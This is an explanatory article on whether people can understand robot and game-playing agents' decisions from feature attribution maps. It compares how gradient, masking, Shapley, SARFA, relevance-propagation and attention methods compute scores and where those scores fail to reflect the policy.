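# Whether people can understand a robot's decisions from feature attribution maps

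## What an attribution map is, and what it takes to understand one

A feature attribution map gives each part of a system's input a score for how much it influenced one output. When the input is an image, engineers usually draw the scores over it as a heat map, called a saliency map. The technique developed alongside image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers have since applied it to embodied agents, which repeatedly sense an environment and act in it, physically or in simulation, so that their actions change what they sense next. A warehouse robot is an embodied agent, and so is a program that plays a video game. Computing these maps is now routine, but researchers have studied much less often whether the people who read them come to understand what drives the agent's decisions.

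Suppose a robot arm is at a table with two cups. Someone types "bring my cup", and the arm reaches for the other one. An engineer opens the log and finds the camera image from just before the reach, overlaid with a heat map that is red over the cup the arm took. The robot's software may be unable to tell the two cups apart, or it may be able to, but the instruction hardly affects where the arm goes. The red patch is consistent with both explanations, which require different repairs.

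Both stories have a basis in real systems. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) studied this request in vision-language-action (VLA) policies, large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Such models tend to treat "my cup" as "a cup", and without extra help they chose among lookalikes more or less at random.

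Evidence for the other story comes from *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object. On real robots, the VLA policy π0.5 still picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%. Another policy, GR00T N1.7, did so in 90.8% and 3.3% of trials. Yet a linear classifier trained on the policies' internal activations could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly. In one simulated example, the researchers changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and mapped the model's attention, the internal weights that link the target word to regions of the image. The attention stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm grasped both times. The map matched the behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this does not establish that attention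 caused it.

### Policies, observations and actions

A policy is the learned function that turns an agent's observations into actions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes it as the set of rules that govern what a robot does in different situations, though in a neural network nobody has written these rules down. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual notation. A deterministic policy maps each state $s$ to one action, $\pi(s) = a$, and a stochastic policy assigns a probability $\pi(a|s)$ to each action. The state is the full situation, but the agent often receives only part of it, called the observation.

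*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes a VLA policy's observation at time $t$ as $o_t = (I_t, s_t)$, where $I_t$ is the camera images and $s_t$ is the state of the robot's body, such as the position and orientation of its hand. The policy also receives a written instruction. It outputs a chunk of several movements, $A_t = [a_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,H_p}]$, and the robot carries out the first few before the policy takes in a new observation. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, each movement is seven numbers for the hand's shift, its rotation and the gripper.

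An attribution map can be a pixel map, which scores places in the camera image, or a state map, which scores named quantities such as a distance sensor's reading, a joint angle, or the position of an object. Saulières counts 54 works that explain single actions by the importance of input features. Of these, 32 use saliency maps, which need an image as input, and 15 apply the general-purpose methods SHAP and LIME to lists of features.

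Each entry in a state map has a name, so the reader knows what was scored, though "joint 4, 0.31" means little to someone who does not know the arm. With a pixel map, the reader has to decide what the highlighted pixels represent. A red patch on a cup might refer to the cup, its handle, its colour, or that spot on the table. Some methods fall between the two and score whole objects. In a Ms. Pac-Man example by Iyer and colleagues (2018), which Saulières reproduces, the agent moves right. The object map is dark on Ms. Pac-Man and on the pills along the right-hand path, and blank on the icon that shows a remaining life.

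### From the decision to the use of the map

Between the robot's decision and anything useful that an engineer does about it lie five steps:

1. The policy turns an observation into an action.
2. A method computes a score for each part of the observation.
3. Software draws the scores, as a heat map or a bar chart.
4. A person looks at the drawing and infers a cause.
5. The person acts on that inference: retrains the policy, moves a camera, takes over control, or lets the robot carry on.

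Any of these can go wrong even when the others go right. The method may assign the score to the wrong region. The colour scale may hide a second cup that scored almost as high as the first. The engineer may see that the cup mattered and wrongly conclude that the policy recognised whose cup it was. Even an engineer who correctly infers that the instruction had little effect may not know which training data would change that.

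In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers in the field mostly measure how well an explanation fits the policy and how well the agent performs. When researchers do involve people, they commonly ask them how understandable or preferable they found the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to test whether an explanation can change what people do, which they call actionability. That seems right for robots, because people usually look at a map to decide whether to intervene.

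### Faithful, intelligible, plausible

Faithfulness is how well the scores match the influence that the inputs really have on the policy. Intelligibility is how well a person can draw correct conclusions about the agent from the map. Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Each can fail while the other two hold:

- Faithfulness fails alone when the map puts its highest score on the cup's handle although the policy steers by the rim. The map looks sensible, and an engineer who only wants to know which cup the arm is heading for gets the right answer from it.
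- Intelligibility fails alone when the scores are right and look right, and the reader still goes astray. The map highlights a cup, the engineer expects a grasp, and the policy was using the cup as an obstacle to steer around.
- Plausibility fails alone when the map lights up a scratch on the table and barely touches the cups. It looks broken. But in training the target cup always stood beside the scratch, the policy does rely on it, and an engineer who believes the map will correctly predict a reach towards the scratch.

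*Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026), which studies models that follow written route directions, describes a real case similar to the obstacle example. The directions said to pass by a stove. The model located the stove correctly but then turned towards it. The image scores alone would show a reader only that the stove mattered. Only a second map, which scored the words of the instruction, showed that "stove" had scored higher than "passing by".

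The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is older than its use in robotics. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language software, separates plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, so two engineers may disagree about how plausible the same map is without either having learned anything about the policy. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people have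 marked. A map then scores well for agreeing with people who do not know what the policy uses.

Robotics papers still often rely on plausibility. In *WorldGuide* (2026), attention maps for simulated manipulation tasks highlight the held object, its destination and the points of contact, and the paper credits the model with "high interpretability" on that basis. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares saliency maps from several versions of a policy and favours the version whose highlights are concentrated on the object and the gripper, though separate performance results also support that choice. A faithful map of a good policy might well look like this, but so might the output of a method that highlights conspicuous objects whatever the policy does. Telling the two apart requires changing the input. *VLA-Trace* (2026) does this by covering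 parts of the camera image, such as the robot's own arm or the background, and measuring how the policy then performs.

### What a user may want to know

Whether a reader can understand a map also depends on the question they want it to answer. Gyevnar and Towers build their proposed tests around questions about the agent's next action, its goals, and the changes that would make it act differently. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask the robot. Together, the two papers cover five things that a user may want to know.

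- What will the agent do next? Gyevnar and Towers would test this by giving people a situation and an explanation and asking them to pick the policy's action from a list. Heat on the left-hand cup suggests a movement to the left, but a grasp, a push and a detour could all produce it. People can also often guess the answer with no explanation at all, which makes a good score hard to interpret.
- Why did it do this? Attribution maps fit this question best. Even so, people often have a comparison in mind. In the dataset of Wachowiak and colleagues, 28% of why-questions named an alternative, such as why the robot had picked an orange and no other fruit. A map for the chosen action may highlight the orange and leave the comparison open.
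- What would change its action? This is a counterfactual question. Formally, the user wants a changed state $s'$ for which $\pi(s') \neq \pi(s)$, or for which the policy takes some particular action. A map gives a hint about where to make the change. It does not show which change would do it: removing the cup, turning it round and painting it blue may have quite different effects.
- What is it trying to achieve, over the whole task or in the next few steps? Nothing in an image map stands for a goal. A map over the instruction can offer clues. In another case from *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, the model should have gone through the doorway on its right before crossing a hallway, but it turned left, and the scores had already moved on to the hallway clause. The paper reads this as a premature jump to the next sub-goal. That is a reasonable reading, though a hard one to check, since Gyevnar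 and Towers know of no objective method for finding an agent's true sub-goal.
- When will it fail? Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a VLA policy that put a can of soup into a basket just as in its training demonstrations. They moved the basket five centimetres to the left, and the soup ended up on the floor. A map from a successful run might highlight the basket, and nothing in it would show how small a shift the policy tolerates.

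Participants in a study by Wachowiak and colleagues gave the highest importance ratings to questions about how the robot would cope with difficulties and make sure that it acted correctly, though these were only 6.1% of the questions in the dataset. Why-questions made up 9.8% and ranked second to last in importance. If this ordering holds more widely, attribution maps are best at answering a question that users care about less than researchers do. It may not hold for engineers, because only four of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot, and all 100 were responding to clips and text rather than dealing with a faulty robot.

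### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

An image classifier takes one picture and returns one label from a fixed list, so a map of that label's score covers the whole decision. A robot policy returns continuous quantities. For π0.5, Jiang and colleagues examined a ten-by-seven block of numbers describing predicted movement, and whoever draws a map has to choose which number or combination of numbers it explains. An agent may also take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach its goal, which would produce more maps than anyone will study. The most awkward problem is that each action changes what the agent senses afterwards. Hiding the cup in one frame may barely change the next movement but still send the arm along a path where every later image is different. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tries to address this by dividing a successful run into phases and scoring how much each kind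 of input contributes to the task's success in each phase. Across 30 simulated LIBERO tasks, it reports that these scores are more faithful to the full run, in which actions affect later observations, than scores based on the immediate change in action.

Few methods so far explain a sequence of actions. Saulières reviewed the literature up to 2024 and found 13 works that do, compared with 90 that explain a single action and 176 that explain a policy as a whole. Saulières suspects this reflects the influence of classifier research, where there are no sequences to explain.

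The evidence from people is similarly skewed, since most studies that showed people attribution maps used game-playing agents and few used robots. According to Saulières, most experiments with saliency maps for agents that learn by trial and error ran on Atari 2600 games, and only 55 of 238 works on explaining such agents included a user study. An Atari agent chooses from a short list of joystick moves, so someone who can predict from a map which way Ms. Pac-Man will turn may not be able to predict where a robot's gripper will close.

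## How the scores are computed

Most attribution methods measure or calculate how changing part of the agent's input affects one number that the policy outputs. They differ in what they change and by how much, so two methods can correctly compute very different scores for the same input, even for a robot with only two distance sensors.

### Two sensors, three sets of scores

The robot drives forward at a speed of

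$$v = \min(1,\ 0.5 \times \min(d_1, d_2))$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances in metres from its left and right sensors, and $v$ is in metres per second. It slows down for whichever obstacle is nearer and never goes faster than 1 m/s. A reading of 6 m means "nothing there". At the moment the left sensor reads 1.0 m and the right one 1.1 m, so the robot moves at 0.5 m/s.

The gradient is the slope of the robot's speed with respect to each sensor reading. If the left obstacle comes one centimetre closer, the robot slows by half a centimetre per second, so the left sensor scores 0.5. The right sensor scores 0 because moving the right obstacle one centimetre closer still leaves the left one nearer, so the speed doesn't change.

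Another method replaces one reading at a time with 6 m, as if that obstacle were gone, and measures the change in the robot's speed. Replacing the left reading raises the speed from 0.5 to only 0.55 m/s, a change of 0.05, because the right obstacle still limits it. The speed stays at 0.5 m/s when the right reading is replaced, a change of 0.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up the whole slowdown. With both readings at 6 m the robot would drive at 1 m/s, so there is a drop of 0.5 m/s to share out. Suppose that the real readings arrive one after the other. If the left one arrives first, it takes off 0.5 and the right one then takes off nothing. If the right one arrives first, it takes off 0.45 and the left one takes off the remaining 0.05. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

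$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5 - 0.05) = -0.275 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0.45) = -0.225$$

| Method | Left sensor (1.0 m) | Right sensor (1.1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Replacement by 6 m | 0.05 | 0 |
| Shapley value | -0.275 | -0.225 |

All three rows are correct. An engineer who wants to know how much a small error in the left sensor matters needs the gradient. Someone deciding whether to clear away the box on the left needs the replacement score, which shows that the robot would barely speed up. Someone who wants to know why the robot is going at half speed needs the Shapley values, because either obstacle alone would have slowed it about as much. The replacement scores are tiny only because removing one obstacle leaves the other in place.

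The robot uses the right sensor even though that sensor has a score of zero. If somebody unplugged it, so that it always read 6 m, and then moved the left box away, the robot would drive toward the right-hand obstacle at full speed.

When both obstacles are moved back to 3 m, half the distance is 1.5, so the speed limit applies and the robot drives at 1 m/s. Both gradients are zero because moving either obstacle by a centimetre doesn't change the speed. Replacing the readings with 6 m doesn't change it either, and Shapley values measured from 6 m are also zero. The map is blank, although the robot would stop if an obstacle came right up to it. Setting either reading to 0 m shows this, since it cuts the speed by 1 m/s, and Shapley values measured from 0 m are 0.5 for each sensor.

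### Gradients

For an output $y$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a gradient map gives each input the score $\partial y / \partial x_i$. Software computes all the scores in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

Images need a little more work, and so do policies with many outputs. Zhao and colleagues, who draw such maps for a VLA policy, hold fixed the direction of the movement that the policy has chosen and differentiate the output along it. If $u$ is that direction and $A(I)$ is the movement predicted from image $I$, this amounts to

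$$s = u \cdot A(I), \qquad g(p) = \left\| \frac{\partial s}{\partial I_p} \right\|$$

where $g(p)$ is the score of pixel $p$, combined over its colour channels. A high score means that a slight change to the pixel would noticeably strengthen or weaken the chosen movement. The map does not show which, because the size of a gradient has no sign.

A slight change to scattered pixels often doesn't correspond to anything that could happen in front of a camera. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* and add that gradient maps of game-playing agents tended to be hard to interpret.

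Integrated gradients deal with the blank map in a different way. As Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, describe it, this method adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

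For the robot with obstacles at 1.0 and 1.1 m and a baseline of 6 m, the scores are -0.5 for the left sensor and 0 for the right. They add up to the same slowdown as the Shapley values, but the left sensor gets all of it because its reading is the smaller one at every point along the line. Two methods with the same baseline and total can therefore give different results about whether the right sensor mattered.

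### Blurring a patch or removing an object

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a change that a person could see and make sense of. Their method, which they built for Atari agents, goes as follows:

1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame.
2. Blend the copy into the original around one pixel, fully at the centre and less and less further out.
3. Run the policy on the altered frame.
4. Take half the squared change in the policy's output as the score for that pixel.
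5. Move to the next location.

In symbols, with $A(I_t)$ for the blurred frame, $M(i,j)$ for a mask centred on pixel $(i,j)$ and $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur added to only the latest frame. $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores for each action before the network turns them into probabilities. If the blur covers the ball in Pong, the agent gets less precise information about the ball's position, and the score measures how much this changes the logits.

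Because the changes in output are squared, a patch that moves the output twice as far gets four times the score, so moderate influences look faint. The sum also runs over all the actions, including those the agent rejected, so a patch can score highly without affecting the action chosen. Raising every logit by the same amount also produces a positive score, even though it leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper-looking maps than probabilities did.

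Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, remove whole objects instead, and measure the change in a Q-value. Q-values come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less, that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Many game-playing agents estimate a Q-value for every available action and take the action with the highest. The score for object $o$ is

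$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o, a)$$

where $s_o$ is the same screen with the object painted over in the background colour. A positive score means that the agent expects more reward with the object there, as with a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. A negative score means that it expects less, as with a ghost. To find the objects, the software compares the screen with a stored picture of each type, which works in a game where every ghost looks the same and would work much less well in a kitchen.

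Covering part of an image also requires choosing a colour. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that black is close to the background of most Atari games, so a black patch more or less deletes what was underneath. On a robot's camera image, a black patch may look like a new object on the table. When covering part of the image makes a robot perform worse, *VLA-Trace* considers both the region and the style of replacement in interpreting the drop. The same caution applies to pixel maps of robot policies generally, since any score from covering a region partly reflects the policy's reaction to the cover.

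### SARFA: focusing on the chosen action

Q-values often rise or fall together. Removing a chess player's queen lowers the value of nearly every move, including moves that have nothing to do with the queen. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives an example in which the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. The methods of Greydanus and Iyer both highlight White's own queen, which takes no part in the tactic. A black pawn is also highlighted because removing it would make a different bishop move better and so affect the policy as a whole, although the pawn has no bearing on the move played.

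Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to screen out both kinds of piece. It first converts the Q-values into relative preferences. For the chosen action $\hat a$,

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $s'$ is the state with the feature removed. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is zero. This is the "specific" part. For the "relevant" part, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the same kind of preferences among the remaining actions, and measures how much removing the feature rearranges them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The score combines the two parts:

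$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

This is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low.

Suppose an agent goes left when its options are to go left, go right or wait, which have Q-values of 3, 2 and 1. The table compares the effects of removing each of three features.

| Effect of removing the feature | Change in Q of "left" | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
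|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three Q-values fall by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only "left" falls, by 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Only "wait" rises, by 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA ignores the feature that matters equally to every action, while object masking does not. SARFA's score in the last row is more debatable. Without that feature the agent would have waited, so anyone asking "why didn't it wait?" would want to see it at the top of the list. SARFA lowers its score from 0.59 to 0.48 because it affects an action other than the one taken. This is reasonable if the person wants to know what supported going left, but a drawback if they have an alternative in mind.

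SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change a Q-learning agent's choices, but it makes the preferences much more extreme, which changes the map. SARFA also needs a list of separate actions with a value for each. A robot policy that learned from demonstrations and outputs joint movements usually has neither.

### Shapley values for state variables

Policies that work from named quantities, such as joint angles, have far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, and this makes Shapley values practical. With $n$ inputs forming the set $F$, the value for input $i$ is

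$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\bigr]$$

where $f(C)$ is the policy's output when the agent knows only the inputs in $C$. The fraction is the share of all orders of arrival in which exactly the inputs in $C$ come before $i$, so this is the calculation from the two-sensor robot extended to any number of inputs.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together make a majority, so all three contribute equally to forming one, and each gets a Shapley value of one third despite their different sizes.

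Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. They add up to the difference between the policy's output when every input is known and its output when none is. Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. If a policy is a mixture of two others, its scores are the same mixture of theirs. These guarantees require a definition of $f(C)$, the policy's output when only the inputs in $C$ are known, and a neural network has no built-in way to run with some of its inputs missing.

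Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over the situations that the agent actually encounters and that match the known inputs. In their example, a car follows the arrows on two road signs, one pointing right with a distance of 10 miles and one pointing left with a distance of 2 miles. For the right turn at the first sign, this method gives the arrow and the distance a score of 0.25 each. The distance gets a score even if the car never uses it, because "10 miles" is enough to identify the sign and therefore the turn. If the car instead chooses at random when the arrow is missing, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance 0.

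The other common option is to fill in missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. An input that the policy does not use then always scores zero. However, the policy has to respond to situations that cannot occur, such as a sign pointing right with a distance of 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues think its output in those situations is uninterpretable. For an engineer looking for a fault, though, it seems worse to give a nonzero score to a sensor that the policy never uses.

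*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared two ways of computing the scores for a physical robot arm trained to push and pull a lever, and got different results. KernelSHAP fills in missing values as if the inputs were independent. Causal SHAP also counts an input's effect on other inputs, using an order of cause and effect that the engineer supplies. KernelSHAP gave more credit to the distances between hand and lever, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles, which carry much of the same information. At the moment of the grasp, causal SHAP ranked the lever's angle last overall, while KernelSHAP gave it considerably more weight. Remman and colleagues found the low ranking curious, since an arm must know where a lever is to grasp it. They attribute this to causal SHAP passing some of the credit to inputs earlier in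 the order.

### Relevance propagation and attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation changes nothing in the input. It starts with the output value and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ in the next layer, and $R$ is relevance. The result shows how the network computed its output, which depends on its wiring. Below the speed limit, two small networks could both compute the two-sensor robot's speed, one as $0.5\,[d_1 - \max(0, d_1 - d_2)]$ and the other as $0.5\,[d_2 - \max(0, d_2 - d_1)]$, and always give the same answer. A common variant of the method passes relevance back only along positive contributions. With readings of 1.0 and 1.1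 m, it assigns all the relevance to the left sensor in the first network and to the right sensor in the second. The basic rule above gives the left sensor 0.5 and the right sensor 0 in both networks, so the choice of rule deserves as much care as the choice of baseline does in other methods.

Attention maps also come from inside the network. In a VLA policy, an attention layer mixes information from different image patches and words. The weight on patch $p$ is

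$$\alpha_p = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_p/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{p'} e^{q \cdot k_{p'}/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q$ is a list of numbers representing what is being updated, such as a word or an action, $k_p$ is a similar list for the patch, and $d$ is their length. The layer multiplies the content of each patch by its weight and adds up the results. A weight of 0.4 therefore means that 40% of the mix comes from that patch. The patch may contain little that affects the action, and later layers may discard it. There are also many such layers, each with several sets of weights, and whoever draws the map has to pick one or average them.

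*ActGaze* (2026) trains an extra part of the network to predict which image patches matter for the action and uses the prediction to guide a robot policy. The scores add up to 1 across all the cameras, so the score of a patch in the wrist camera's view can fall just because the score of a patch in another camera's view rises.

### Random masks

Covering one patch at a time misses inputs that back each other up, as the two obstacles did. RISE, a method for images, covers many randomly chosen parts at once, runs the policy on each altered image, and scores a pixel by the average output over the images in which it stayed visible:

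$$S(p) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\bar m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(p)$$

where $M_i$ is the $i$-th random mask, $N$ is the number of masks, and $\bar m$ is the average proportion left visible. LIME also hides random combinations, but it first divides the image into segments and then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the output from which segments are visible. The coefficients become the scores. For the two-sensor robot, fitting such a formula to all four combinations with equal weight gives -0.275 and -0.225, the same as the Shapley values. With more inputs the two usually differ, unless LIME weights the combinations in a particular way, which is how KernelSHAP works.

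LIME's maps depend heavily on how the software segments the image, and random masks have their own settings. Huber and colleagues report that people often adjust the segmentation and mask settings until the maps look reasonable, and object that this does not make a map match what the agent uses.

### Which output to explain

Each of these formulas explains a single output, but a robot has several. Suppose the two-sensor robot also steers towards the more open side, with a turning rate of $0.4 \times (d_1 - d_2)$. The gradients for turning are 0.4 and -0.4, so the right sensor, which scored zero for speed, matters as much as the left one for turning. It would therefore be wrong to title a map of either output alone "what the robot is responding to".

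Remman and colleagues drew a separate chart for each of their arm's four outputs, three for the joints and one for the gripper. While the arm was pushing the lever with its gripper closed, the gap between the gripper's fingers was the least important input for moving the joints. For the gripper output, all but one of the inputs counted towards keeping it closed. The output a map explains may not be the decision a person sees. The gripper opens if its output is zero or above and closes if it is below. An input that moves the output from 0.9 to 0.1 therefore gets a large score even though the gripper stays open, while one that moves it from 0.05 to -0.05 gets a small score even though it closes the gripper.

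Zhao and colleagues combine the outputs into one number, which saves the reader from studying many maps, but the result depends on how the software scales shifts, rotations and gripper commands relative to each other. An engineer who wants to make a specific comparison can do better by explaining a difference, such as the Q-value of going left minus the Q-value of waiting.

For agents that learn from rewards, researchers must also choose whether to explain the action or the expected reward. Greydanus and colleagues map both, showing the policy in blue and the agent's estimate of its future reward in red. In one frame of Space Invaders, the blue map highlighted the alien that the agent was about to aim at, while the red map also highlighted the place where it had just destroyed another. Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action, mix the two. Huber and colleagues saw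 Q-values of around 1 in some Ms. Pac-Man states and around 50 in others, so a large change in a Q-value may reflect only a change in the state's overall value. To isolate the choice of action, they use the advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the state's overall value.

Beechey and colleagues distinguish between what the agent does, the reward it actually gets, and the reward someone predicts. At the first junction in their example, the two routes are equally long. The arrow makes the car turn right, so the arrow gets credit for the behaviour, but its score for the outcome is zero because turning left would have been just as good. An earlier version of this work, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that Shapley values for an agent's reward estimate explain only that estimate and need not be related to how the agent behaves or how well it does.

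A robot's inputs may be scored by how much each contributes to completing the task. In 25 of the 30 simulated tasks in *IMPACT-VLA*, the kind of input that contributed most to success (camera images, body state or instruction) changed between phases of the movement. A single set of scores for the whole run would not have shown this change.

### What a map costs

Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the policy already computes them. A gradient map takes one run of the policy and one backward pass, and relevance propagation takes about the same amount of computation. But each output requires its own backward pass, so mapping all 70 numbers that π0.5 predicts at a time would take 70 backward passes.

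Methods that alter the input need only the policy's inputs and outputs, and each run shows the effect on every output, but they need many runs. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces the runs for an 80-by-80 frame from 6,400 to 256. The same spacing on a 224-by-224 camera image would take about 2,000 runs of a model that may be very large. Removing objects takes far fewer runs. Iyer and colleagues give the number as $2k$ for $k$ objects, though $k+1$ are enough if the software stores the result for the unaltered screen. Random masks are among the slowest methods, and Huber and colleagues had to consider only settings that produced a map within three seconds. A robot that chooses a movement ten times a second would make 30 choices in that time, so such a map is useful for reviewing a log but too slow for supervising the robot live.

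Computing exact Shapley values requires the output for every combination of inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Two sensors have 4 combinations, the lever robot's eight inputs have 256, and the 20 inputs of an earlier version by Remman and Lekkas have more than a million. Each combination also requires averaging over many possible values for the missing inputs. Remman and Lekkas therefore used Deep SHAP, an approximation designed for neural networks.

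In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train separate networks to predict the scores. Once trained, a network gives the scores for all the inputs in one run. They tested this on agents playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game. In the largest version, with 36 inputs and about 69 billion combinations, training took about 1.9 million updates. Nobody can check those scores against exact ones, but in a version with eight inputs the mean squared error was below 0.01. The predictions also become outdated if the agent keeps learning. In a test on the small game, errors rose sharply as the policy improved, unless the explaining networks were updated at least ten times for each policy update.

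Measuring the effect on a whole task takes the most work, because the robot has to repeat the task for each change to the input. In simulation, this takes computer time. On a physical robot, someone would have to put the cups back on the table after every run.

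## When the map does not match what the policy uses

Even when an attribution map is computed correctly, an input's score can fail to match its influence on the policy. The causes are technical, and an engineer can test for most of them without showing the map to anyone.

### Images the policy has never met

A masking score partly reflects how the policy reacts to the mask itself, because the policy was trained on real scenes and never learned how to respond to a grey square in the middle of the picture.

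In work published in 2022, Huber and colleagues measured how much this matters for agents that play four Atari games. They hid the whole screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen) in the order the map ranked them, and recorded the agent's output at each step. If a map ranks the pixels well, the output climbs early, so the area under the curve is large. They ran the test once with black as the cover and once with random noise, and included randomly generated maps for comparison. The table gives the average areas for 1,000 Pac-Man screens.

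| How the method masks | What the map explains | Test with black cover | Test with noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | Expected reward | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Grey squares | Expected reward | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | Expected reward | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| SARFA, black circles | Choice of action | 1.70 | -0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred circles | Choice of action | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | Choice of action | 0.06 | -0.22 |

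Maps made with black masks easily beat random maps when the test also hid pixels in black, but did worse than random maps when it used noise. Maps made with grey squares showed the reverse. Frostbite followed this pattern but Breakout did not, and results varied a lot from screen to screen. Blurring did not solve the problem, although researchers had adopted it partly to avoid choosing a colour. Some of the agents gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the real one, which suggests that their output for such screens means very little.

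An engineer can check for this problem by drawing the map twice with different covers. If a region ranks high with only one of them, the cover is probably responsible. With a robot, the engineer can also take the cup off the table and photograph the scene again, which gives the policy the kind of picture it might really receive.

### Maps that survive random weights

A more basic fault is that a map can depend on the picture and hardly at all on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this and ran them on image classifiers. The model randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps from before and after. The data randomisation test trains another network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, so it cannot learn anything meaningful, and compares its maps with the original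 ones. A map that explains the network should change considerably in both tests.

Plain gradients passed the test, and so did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the two failing methods are essentially edge detectors. Their maps could outline a cup neatly even if the robot's network had random weights.

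*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the test pictures. The study put more than one object in each picture and trained different networks to report different objects. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was reporting and passed the check. In a picture with only one object, a trained network and a random one may well produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

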